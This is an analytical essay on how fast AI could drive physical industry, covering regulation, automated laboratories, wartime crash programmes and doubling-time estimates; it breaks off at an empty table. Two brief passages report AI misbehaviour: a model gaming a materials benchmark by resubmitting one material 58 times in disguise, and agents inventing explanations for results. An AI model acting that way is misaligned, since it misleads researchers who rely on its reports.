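In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that regulation can slow an industrial explosion but is very unlikely to stop one. If a single American state bans robot factories, they move to a neighbouring state, which collects the profits. If the whole United States bans them and China doesn't, China ends up with a much larger industrial base. If both agree to a ban, they still have to prevent every other country from building or importing the robots and the AI for as long as the temptation lasts. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes". Erdil and Besiroglu doubt, for much the same reason, that regulation could hold without lasting global coordination.

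Nuclear power is hard to reconcile with this argument, because some countries have gone without it while their neighbours kept using it. Austria finished a reactor in 1978, narrowly voted against starting it and has never used it. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum. Germany closed its last three in April 2023, during an energy crisis. Other countries approved nuclear power, above all France and China, but the world's reactors produced about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006.

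Strict rules were only part of the reason. Reactors were also expensive, and coal and gas were usually cheaper. A country without reactors could burn gas and stay about as rich as its neighbours, which limits what we can learn about AI from nuclear power. Binder is considering gains so large that a country refusing them would fall far behind within a few years. The nuclear record shows that rules can last for decades despite moderate losses, but it contains no example of a loss on the scale he describes.

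Governments can drop rules very quickly when the loss is sudden and obvious, as American officials did for vaccines under Operation Warp Speed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany exempted liquefied natural gas terminals from environmental impact assessments, and the first one opened that December, ten months after the chancellor announced the plan. Gas had few determined opponents, but the same government postponed closing its nuclear reactors by only a few months, until April 2023, despite the energy crisis.

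Competition over AI is already weakening some rules. Trump presented the December permitting law as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). Even nuclear licensing has sped up now that data centres need the power. In December 2025, American regulators finished the safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, rather than the 27 originally scheduled. The faster review fits Binder's argument, although it came 46 years after the Three Mile Island accident hardened American opinion against nuclear power.

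The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere". It would need advanced chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. A few governments could therefore cut off a country that broke a ban, at least until it learned to make its own chips. How long a ban lasts depends heavily on how many countries could break it. Suppose each country able to start an industrial explosion has a 1% chance of breaking the ban in any year, independently of the others. The ban then has a 13% chance of lasting ten years if there are 20 such countries, and a 74% chance if there are three.

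Delay matters more for the speed of a takeoff than for whether an industrial explosion eventually happens. A fast takeoff lasts two years at most, so three years of permits and lawsuits would keep new factories from contributing to it. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive, which is fair if the question is only whether the explosion happens.

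The length of the delay would also depend on which country gave approval. If automated production doubles every year, as Binder estimates, a country with 1% of the world's industry would need between six and seven years to match the rest of the world's current output. China, with about 30% of world manufacturing, would need little more than a year.

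## Trials of automated laboratories

Most experiments in chemistry and materials science don't require permits or human volunteers. A new experiment can start once someone has decided what to try, prepared the samples and found a free machine. In a closed-loop laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory, a model proposes a set of experiments, robots prepare the samples, instruments measure them, and the model uses the data to choose the next set.

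An automated laboratory removes many of the delays that people cause. The model plans quickly, robots work through the night, and software analyses each measurement as it arrives. But cells don't grow any faster, and a powder still has to react in the oven for as long as before. Annealing (heating a material so that its atoms settle into place) also takes just as long, as do ageing tests, in which engineers use a battery or a component until it wears out.

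In the dispute over Kelly's essay, the minimum length of a project was *t* × max(*D*, *N*/*P*). A closed loop can save time by running more experiments at once, which raises *P*; by choosing them better so that each discovery needs fewer, which lowers *N* and perhaps *D*; or by making each experiment shorter, which lowers *t*. Once *N*/*P* is smaller than *D*, adding robots no longer shortens the project.

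### A-Lab and its critics

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its software picks compounds that calculations predict to be stable and proposes recipes based on the scientific literature. Robots mix and heat the ingredients. The lab then identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, a way of working out a crystal's structure from how it scatters X-rays. If a recipe fails, an algorithm proposes another.

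In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It had tried 355 recipes, or about 21 a day. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Many of the predicted compounds had their elements in a strict order, but known compounds with the same elements arranged randomly fitted the X-ray data at least as well.

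About two years after their original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They checked the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. They also explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The critics were therefore right about novelty, although the team still counts far more correct identifications than the critics did.

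A-Lab's main gain was more experiments per day. Only six of the original 41 successes needed the feedback loop, since the rest came from recipes based on the literature. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that A-Lab now iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The powders still have to bake, so most of that speed probably comes from handling many samples at once and running continuously. People still have to verify the results, and that work grows in proportion to the number of powders made.

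### GPT-5 and a cheaper protein

One of the largest trials since then used a language model to choose the experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open bacteria. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness.

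GPT-5 designed plates that each held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 29,500 different mixtures. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another research group achieved in 2025, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

Besides speeding up the work, GPT-5 suggested several of the cheap ingredients that the other group's recipe depended on, before it had seen that group's paper. Only two of its 480 plate designs had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars in it.

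The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of the closed loop. The benchmark came from a separate project, and no human team worked on the same problem with the same robots. Halfway through the trial, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and the other group's paper. Costs then fell sharply, but nobody can tell how much of the drop came from each change.

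The headline result also depended on people, who ran the final comparison by hand in small tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen than on the robots' plates. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield on plates, so the robots' measurements were only a rough guide to the final result. When the team used another finalist to make twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six of them.

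### Where the six months went

The six rounds took about 180 days, or about 30 days each on average. The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours. GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and design new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Incubation and GPT-5's work together took about 3% of the average round. The remaining time included running an average of 80 plates through the robots, ordering new ingredients and fixing solutions in which solids had formed. The laboratory also had other customers, and when it was busy the plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

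The last three rounds took only two months in total, so the team was already cutting these delays. If it removed all of them, and each round took 20 hours of incubation, an hour of planning and three hours of work by robots, six rounds would take six days. The table shows how various changes would affect the trial at its actual pace and in this hypothetical laboratory, assuming enough equipment for larger batches in both cases.

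| Change | At the actual pace | With no waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 6 days |
| Half as many rounds | 90 days | 3 days |
| Twice as many samples per round | 180 days | 6 days |
| Half the incubation time | About 178 days | 3.5 days |

Doubling the samples saves time only if the larger batches make some of the rounds unnecessary. If a laboratory chooses *n* mixtures at random, the best of them has an even chance of being in the top

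1 − (1/2)^(1/*n*)

of all possible mixtures, which is roughly 0.69/*n*. GPT-5 tested about 5,000 mixtures per round. At random, the best of 5,000 would typically be in the top 0.014%, and the best of 10,000 in the top 0.007%. If yields follow a bell curve, that is an improvement from about 3.6 to 3.8 standard deviations above the average. GPT-5 wasn't choosing at random and could also learn from the extra results, so the benefit might be larger, but returns to bigger batches clearly diminish.

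The team could probably also have reached the same recipe in fewer rounds by letting GPT-5 read the literature from the start. GPT-5 designed the first round from memory and couldn't read the literature until the fourth.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and autonomous laboratories as a way to remove it. In the trial, the model and the robots greatly reduced the planning and pipetting, but a round still took weeks. This mildly supports the case for a fast takeoff, because most of the remaining delay came from logistics, not biology. A better-organised laboratory could shorten that delay without speeding up the reaction.

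### How many experiments an algorithm saves

Researchers often report an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a result divided by the number the algorithm needs. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, found a median of 6 and a range of 1.3 to 100 in published comparisons. Only 40% of the 111 studies they found on self-driving laboratories included a direct effort to measure performance.

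The median overstates the algorithms' advantage because the usual comparison is with random choice, and a competent chemist would not choose experiments at random. Many of the comparisons also replay old data instead of running new experiments. The factor also depends on the target. In Gongora and colleagues' study of 3D-printed structures, the algorithm was 18 times as efficient when the target was the best result from a regular grid of designs, and 56 times as efficient when the target was the algorithm's own best result.

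Comparisons with people are rare. In a simple simulated search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and an algorithm needed ten. Shields and colleagues ran a harder test, in which 50 chemists and an algorithm tried to increase the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

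Running fewer experiments doesn't always save time. Gongora and colleagues' grid had 600 designs, and the algorithm matched the grid's best result with about 33 tests. Suppose each test takes a day and a laboratory can run 100 at once. The grid would take six days, while 33 tests that each depend on the last would take 33 days. The algorithm saves time when experiments have to run one after another anyway, or when equipment is scarce.

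*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which agents based on GPT-5.5 grew 18 thin films of a battery material, one after another, choosing the temperature for each. The agents alternated between temperatures they predicted would work and temperatures they predicted would fail, which was a sensible way to expose their own mistakes. Their first guess, 600°C, was wrong. By the tenth film they had found that ordered crystals form at 650°C, and the best film was the thirteenth, grown at 670°C.

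This is real experimental reasoning, but the problem was easy because the agents controlled only one variable and researchers already knew a good deal about its effects. If 18 films had been grown at evenly spaced temperatures between 250 and 750°C, the temperatures would have been 29 degrees apart, so at least one would have fallen in the best window, from 650 to 690°C. With enough deposition chambers, a laboratory could have grown all 18 at once. The agents' method would be more valuable with many variables, because an even grid would then require too many experiments.

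### Getting an answer sooner

The clearest case of shortening an experiment predates language models. In 2020, researchers at Stanford University, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute looked for ways to charge batteries quickly without wearing them out. Running one battery until it failed could take more than a month, so they trained a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges. An algorithm then chose which charging methods to test next. The search covered 224 methods in 16 days. The researchers estimated that testing them all to failure would have taken more than 500 days.

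The researchers saved time by predicting the outcome from early measurements, although the batteries aged no faster than before. They could make these predictions because they had already run 124 similar batteries to failure. As with biomarkers of ageing, the predictions may not hold for new cases. A new kind of battery might fail in a different way and would need long tests again before anyone could trust the prediction.

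A second method avoids waiting for each reaction to settle. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University reported a laboratory that changes the mixture continuously as it flows through a thin tube and measures it every half second. Earlier systems waited up to an hour for each mixture to finish reacting. The new one collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. The method works for liquids that react quickly in a tube, but it wouldn't help with a powder that has to bake overnight.

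### Set-up, repairs and false results

"Without human intervention" usually describes only the work done after people have set up the equipment and before something goes wrong. At Ginkgo, staff wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the solutions and loaded the machines. At A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the work and alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested its AutoLabs system on five experiments of increasing difficulty, the robot could fully carry out only two, according to R&D World.

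AI is starting to do some of the set-up as well. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns photographs of a laboratory into a working simulation, practises in it, then refines its movements on the real robots. It learned to open the spring-loaded drawer of an instrument built for human hands. In its main demonstration, it made tiny light-emitting crystals on a 96-well plate after a person supplied some initial information and approved the plan. The reaction still took eight hours. The system's step-by-step reasoning was too slow for a chemical workflow, so it saved successful movements as ordinary programs that run without the AI until something unexpected happens.

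If this approach becomes reliable, the need for human set-up will be a much weaker objection, because each new skill can be copied to other laboratories as software. So far the evidence is a few demonstrations, and a robot that can open one drawer may fail to open a different one.

Weak measurement is harder to fix by adding robots. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张梦然, 2026), a Science and Technology Daily article, describes an October prototype from Google that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In one screen, the system found what appeared to be a better molecule, but once controls were included, they showed that it didn't recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round, but it corrected the mistake only because the experiment had the right controls. Researchers still review the designs and supervise the robot.

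*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can follow a correct protocol, get a real result and then invent an explanation for it, which nothing in the physical loop will catch. This matters less when the goal is a cheaper recipe, which works whatever the explanation, than when the next ten experiments depend on the explanation. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, therefore want to judge these laboratories by how well their records support their claims, not by a single acceleration factor.

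Most of the trials also tune a known process to optimise something an instrument can measure. An exception is a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies yeast. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that the robot identified biological questions, proposed experiments and used the results to revise its knowledge. Yeast is one of the best-understood organisms, so it is a good starting point but also an unusually favourable test case.

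Investors and governments are betting that these problems are temporary. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million to build AI scientists and the laboratories they would use. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient", so even a company that sells AI science accepts part of Kelly's argument. Ginkgo opened its laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, with runs starting at $39. It is also building a 97-robot laboratory for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that should open by 2030, so a fast takeoff that began in 2027 could be over before the laboratory opened.

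### What carries over to chips and robots

Better chips and robots, unlike a cheaper protein, would speed up recursive improvement. But developing them differs from the work in the trials in ways that change which gains are available.

Chip factories already move wafers automatically and run day and night, so they have long had many of the benefits a closed loop brings to a university laboratory. Further gains have to come from choosing experiments better or getting results sooner. These gains could be large, because a full wafer run takes about three months and engineers often need several in a row. Eliminating one run would save about as much time as eliminating three of Ginkgo's 30-day rounds.

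The best evidence on chips comes from Lam Research, which makes machines for chip factories. In 2023 its researchers had engineers and algorithms compete to tune a simulated etching process as cheaply as possible. The engineers did better at the start, when general knowledge helped most, and the algorithms did better near the end. When an expert started the work and an algorithm finished it, reaching the target cost about half as much as when the expert worked alone. Language models now have some of the general knowledge that the algorithms lacked, so they might be able to do both parts. But a simulated process has no faulty sensors or contaminated chambers, and engineers in a real factory also have to make each step work with hundreds of others.

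New chip materials are further from automation. The start-up Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to find insulators that conduct heat well, which would make it easier to stack memory on top of processors. Its *Material Discovery Bench* reports that the models found more than 500 previously unknown candidates that passed its computational tests, but only one came with a plausible recipe for making it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, disguising it by describing larger blocks of the same crystal. These models were from mid-2026 and newer ones may write better recipes, but the results suggest that there are already many more ideas for materials than ways to make them.

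A closed-loop laboratory could test many such recipes, and some organisations are moving in that direction. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* reports that Periodic Labs is helping a chipmaker with heat problems. SLAC (2026), a US national laboratory, is leading a new federal project on autonomous catalysis research and is involved in others on microelectronics. But a recipe that works in a small laboratory still needs further development before it can be used in commercial chips. Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator in 2007 after about a decade of research, much of it spent making the new material compatible with the rest of the transistor.

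Robots should benefit sooner, at least in software. Trying to pick something up takes seconds, the robot can often detect whether it succeeded, and a company can run thousands of attempts at once in simulation or on real machines. Bai and colleagues' system already develops robot skills this way. Hardware takes longer to test. A joint that has to last 10,000 hours needs almost 14 months of continuous running at normal load. Engineers can shorten the test by using heavier loads or finding an early sign of wear, but they first have to show that the method they choose predicts how the joint will fail in ordinary use.

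## Past crash programmes

Most of the lead times so far come from organisations that had to stay within budget and satisfy officials. In a takeoff, a government might care about little except speed. The closest precedents are the crash programmes of the Second World War and the Covid-19 pandemic. The table compares four projects from those programmes with a recent one that failed.

| Project | Start | First result | Near full pace |
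|---|---|---|---|
| Calship shipyard, Los Angeles | Construction began, January 1941 | First ship delivered after 13 months | A ship built in 31 days, after 29 months |
| Willow Run bomber plant, Michigan | Construction began, April 1941 | First bomber flew after 13 months | About one bomber an hour, after 36 months |
| B Reactor, Hanford, Washington | Construction began, October 1943 | Chain reaction after 12 months | Full power after 16 months |
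| Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | Virus genome published, January 2020 | Emergency authorisation after 11 months | Vaccines open to all American adults after 15 months |
| Mesquite shell plant, Texas | Contract signed, late 2022 | None after more than three years | None |

All four successful programmes produced something in about a year, but the shipyard and the bomber plant needed another one to two years to reach full pace. At that speed, a two-year takeoff would leave time for one round of new factories and perhaps the start of a second.

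### Liberty ships

Liberty ships were plain cargo ships that American yards built in the Second World War to replace the ones German submarines were sinking. In the First World War, West Coast yards had averaged 309 days from laying the keel to delivering a somewhat smaller ship, according to a wartime report in Time. At the four largest Liberty yards, the first ships took 159 to 273 days and the last took 25 to 48 (Thompson, 1997, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). One yard finished a ship in about a week as a publicity stunt.

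These figures exaggerate the saving because workers assembled about 80% of the steel in workshops before they laid the keel. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021) puts the total construction time in 1943 at about 85 days, including 35 days of fabrication. But slipways were limited, so moving work off them greatly increased throughput. American yards delivered an average of 3.4 Liberty ships a day in 1943.

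The builders saved more time by starting ships before the yards were complete. They also chose an old-fashioned steam engine because the navy needed all the turbines. Setting up a yard was harder to speed up. A senior official told Congress in 1942 that it took about a year to get one "really producing".

The yards gained some of their speed by accepting lower quality. Early in 1942 the agency in charge of safety inspections told yards and inspectors that finishing ships early mattered more than full durability. Thompson reports that over 15% of the fleet suffered serious fractures, and that the Calship vessels built with the least labour were the most likely to crack. Design changes in 1943 greatly reduced the risk of fractures.

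### The experience curve

Workers also became faster with practice. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a rule, now called the experience curve, for how the cost of a product falls as a factory makes more of it:

cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first unit × *n*^b

Here b is negative, and each doubling of the total number made cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^b. Calship's first Liberty ship took 1.735 million hours of labour and its 336th took 475,000, which fits b = −0.22, or 14% fewer hours with each doubling. On this curve, the tenth ship takes 40% fewer hours than the first, and the hundredth takes 40% fewer than the tenth. A product that companies make by the thousand therefore gets cheap much sooner than reactors or chip factories, which they build a few at a time.

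The curve doesn't show what caused the gain. Calship bought bigger cranes and more welding equipment over time, and Thompson's 1997 draft attributed most of the gain to this investment and almost none to learning. The published version, Thompson (2001), made the weaker claim that estimates of learning are sensitive to the data on equipment.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studied wartime costs for more than 500 military products. It attributes about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a trend that continued over time regardless of how much a factory made. If that holds generally, making ten years' worth of output in one year would bring only part of the usual ten-year saving. The effect of experience also varied widely between products.

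The rule is least reliable for new inventions. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), it applies only once a technology is on the market, and costs may rise before then.

### Aircraft and the slow start at Willow Run

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. According to Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023), two prominent economists thought the country lacked the capacity, but the industry made about twice that number in 1944. *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024) reports that output by weight rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, doubling every ten months on average. Much of this growth came from adding people and buildings. Airframe companies employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943.

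William Knudsen, the General Motors president who led the early mobilisation, expected tooling up to take 18 months and reaching peak output another 18, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant roughly kept to that schedule. The government asked Ford for 1,200 B-24 bombers in December 1940, and construction of the plant began in April 1941 (Weber, 2001, *A Historical Perspective*). The first bomber flew on 15 May 1942, but Ford had made only 56 by the end of that year. Production reached about one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944.

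The building was ready long before the production line worked well. A B-24 had 450,000 parts, compared with 15,000 for a car, according to Assembly Magazine. Ford pressed many of them with hard steel dies, which suit long production runs but take longer to make and alter than the softer dies aircraft companies used, so every design change caused delays. The army eventually reduced these delays by having factories build a standard model and modifying the planes at separate centres. Ford also had trouble training and keeping workers at a site far from Detroit, and in one month it lost more people than it hired.

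The B-24 was an existing aircraft, but the army ordered the much more advanced B-29 into production before its prototype had flown. According to Kirtland Air Force Base, engines kept catching fire and key parts arrived late. By the end of 1943 the factories had delivered almost 100 B-29s, but only about 15 were fit to fly. The first combat mission came in June 1944, 33 months after the first production order. Starting production early probably still saved time, but the factories turned out faulty aircraft that mechanics then had to fix one by one.

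### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how fast a crash programme can build something new. It cost about $2 billion, and roughly nine tenths of that went on plants and materials. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction in December 1942, a few weeks after physicists in Chicago had run the first nuclear reactor at half a watt. Less than two years later, B Reactor started up at Hanford. The chemical company DuPont had designed it to produce 250 million watts. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, two and a half years after Roosevelt's approval.

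The Manhattan Project saved time mainly by building plants before anyone knew which method would work. A bomb needed either plutonium, which reactors make, or a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common one. The army built the Hanford reactors for plutonium and three kinds of separation plant for uranium. It started building the largest separation plant before engineers had a working version of the porous metal barrier the plant needed. They switched to a new barrier in January 1944, and the plant contributed little until the spring of 1945. Copper was scarce, so the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to make magnet coils for another plant.

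Mistakes in the new equipment still took time to find and fix. The first of those magnets short-circuited, and the manufacturer had to take them back for cleaning. B Reactor shut down soon after starting because it was producing xenon-135, which absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Earlier reactors had run at too little power to reveal the problem, but physicists found the cause within days. DuPont had given B Reactor a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling them overcame the effect. Plutonium production also involved waits that money could not remove, since the uranium had to spend weeks in the reactor and more weeks cooling before chemists could process it.

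B Reactor took a year to build, while a reactor of the newest design took ten years in Georgia. The two times are not directly comparable, because B Reactor generated no electricity, had no containment building and discharged its cooling water into the Columbia River. No independent regulator had to approve it, and the government is still cleaning up the site.

### Operation Warp Speed

A vaccine can take ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), from the audit office of the US Congress. The American programme of that name, which began in May 2020, helped produce Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. It spent more than $30 billion on developing, making and buying them, according to Rappler. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation:

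| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making the first batch and preparing the first trial | 63 |
| Early trials, until the large trial began | 133 |
| Large trial, until the application | 126 |
| Review by the FDA | 18 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Designing it that quickly depended on the years researchers had already spent developing the technology and studying related coronaviruses.

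GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, so the doses of any vaccine that failed would have gone to waste. The government also backed several candidates that worked in different ways. If six candidates each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 88%. Backing several mattered because some candidates arrived much later than Moderna's or never won American authorisation.

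The large trial had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus naturally:

waiting time = infections needed ÷ (unvaccinated volunteers × monthly infection rate)

If 0.5% of 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers fall ill each month, a vaccine trial that needs 150 infections will reach that number in two months. Moderna's trial had numbers close to these. If the virus had been spreading a tenth as fast, the same trial would have needed 20 months or ten times as many volunteers. More volunteers would not have shortened the gap between doses or the two months of safety follow-up that the FDA wanted. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have produced a result sooner, but governments were not willing to do that in 2020.

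Even so, the programme was far faster than the development of an ordinary drug such as lecanemab, which took almost 13 years. The programme benefited because its target disease causes symptoms within days and was spreading everywhere, whereas Alzheimer's disease, which lecanemab treats, progresses over years.

### Artillery shells after 2022

The United States has had much less success with 155 mm artillery shells, although it has made them for decades. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the army set out to raise production from about 14,000 shells a month to 100,000 by October 2025. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that the army had reached only 36,000 a month by March 2026. Vandiver (2026) puts the spending between February 2022 and September 2025 at $4.5 billion.

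The metal bodies of the shells were the limiting factor, according to Army Times (2026). The new plant at Mesquite, Texas, cost $469 million and was supposed to make 30,000 bodies a month, but by March 2026 it had not made one that met the specifications. To save time, the army had accepted a plan to adapt equipment designed for an older shell, although the process was unproven and officials knew the plan was risky. The same kind of gamble had worked in the Manhattan Project, but this time no other plant was ready to make up for the failure.

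The other plants did better where the process was familiar. One in Pennsylvania met its goal of 21,000 a month. Another was making only 15,000 of its planned 35,000 because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. Experience with a product is therefore little help if the factory has to learn a new process to make it.

Ending the shortage of metal parts might only expose another shortage. In Europe, companies are expanding shell forging faster than explosive and propellant production, according to Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026).

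The shell programme is a weak test of what unlimited money can do, however, because the government called it urgent but gave it far less priority than the wartime programmes. It cost about 0.005% of economic output a year, while wartime aircraft purchases peaked at 10% of the country's pre-war output. It also lacked wartime coordination. *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had no general plan linking production and funding to what the forces need.

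### How well the precedents apply to a takeoff

Crash programmes become famous because they succeed, so the famous ones make lead times look easier to shorten than they usually are. Naval Gazing notes that the United States produced only about 60% of the output it had targeted in February 1942 for that year and the next, though shipbuilding met its goals. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but researchers still had no working vaccine 40 years later.

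Slack capacity also made the wartime programmes faster than a takeoff might be. About 15% of American workers were unemployed in 1940, and in 1942 the government stopped car production, which freed factories, machine tools and experienced managers. In a rush to build chip factories, ASML and TSMC would already be working at their limits, and even a rich newcomer such as Terafab has to buy from the same few suppliers. The wartime record is probably a better guide to robot production than to chip production, because carmakers have plants they could convert.

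Ilzetzki's findings suggest that slack explains only part of the increase in output. The US economy was already close to full employment when the country entered the war, yet aircraft output kept rising steeply. When orders increased, productivity grew 60 to 100% more in the plants already working closest to their limits. These plants were more likely to adopt assembly lines and pass work to subcontractors. Some of the capacity therefore came from better methods that managers had little reason to look for until they were short of workers and machines.

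Past crash programmes lacked abundant AI labour, which biases the comparison the other way. Ford needed months to design its tools and train tens of thousands of people, but AI might do the design work in days. Once one robot had learned to rivet a wing, the others could copy the skill. The biggest gains would probably be in ordinary skilled work, because skilled workers were scarce everywhere, while the Manhattan Project already had many of the world's best physicists. Even with AI labour, vaccine trials would still have had to wait for volunteers to catch Covid-19, and the B-29's engines would still have needed testing.

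## Calculations of how fast automated industry could copy itself

Ford could order more machine tools for Willow Run, but it had to find and train the riveters. If robots did all the physical work, factories could make their own workforce along with everything else that limits production, and a shortage would last only until they had built more of whatever was short. People who expect an industrial explosion therefore argue that physical bottlenecks can be removed by building more capacity. Whether this happens fast enough to matter in a takeoff depends on how long a fully automated industry would take to build a copy of itself.

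### From directed workers to robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical growth to speed up later and more slowly than AI research. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of robots.

"The Industrial Explosion" describes three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, watching through wearable cameras and advising each person in real time. Later, robots replace the workers. The robots and machines in many factories would together make all the parts for more factories, though no single robot would copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which molecular-scale machines build things.

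Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They get this by multiplying a twofold gain from better work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs. The threefold gain looks much too high. Damon Binder reviews the evidence on factories in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could supply, such as better management. Closing that part of the gap would raise output by 10 to 15%. The office workers who move to manual jobs would also need machines, steel and electricity from plants that already exist.

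### Two rough estimates for robots

For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar first ask how quickly today's factories produce their own value in new goods:

doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value it adds each year

American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would take 2.1 years to add as much value as its capital is worth. (Davidson and Hadshar give these figures in billions, but the government accounts they draw on are in trillions.) If factories put each new machine to work immediately, growth would compound and the capital would double in 1.4 years, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less.

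The ratio covers only the capital in manufacturing. Factories also depend on power stations, mines and railways, which need much more capital for each dollar they earn.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and produces twice as much per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one to two years for two reasons. First, the price assumes that the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each factory would have to repay its cost in one year, and the factory's share of the price would be ten times as high. Second, doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks. Free AI engineering brings the estimate back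 to about a year.

They rightly trust this method less than the first, because a robot can earn its price without making another robot. Their conclusions also vary, from about a year for the first doubling in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

### Von Neumann's growth rate

Binder improves on both estimates by including the whole supply chain. US government input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 edition covers 402 industries, and the detailed calculation uses 398 of them. Other official data show how much machinery and how many buildings each industry holds, and how quickly they wear out.

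In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. With only one kind of good, the calculation is simple:

growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) ÷ capital

Suppose that $1 of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of replacements, and needs 75 cents of capital. The growth rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, so this invented economy doubles in just under 14 months. With hundreds of industries the equation becomes

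*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the inputs it uses up, *D* the capital it has to replace and *B* the capital it needs, and *g* is the growth rate. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest *g* that can be sustained, and it requires one particular mix of industries.

The table shows the doubling times in years that follow from Binder's growth rates, with each row adding a complication to the one above.

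| Included in the calculation | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
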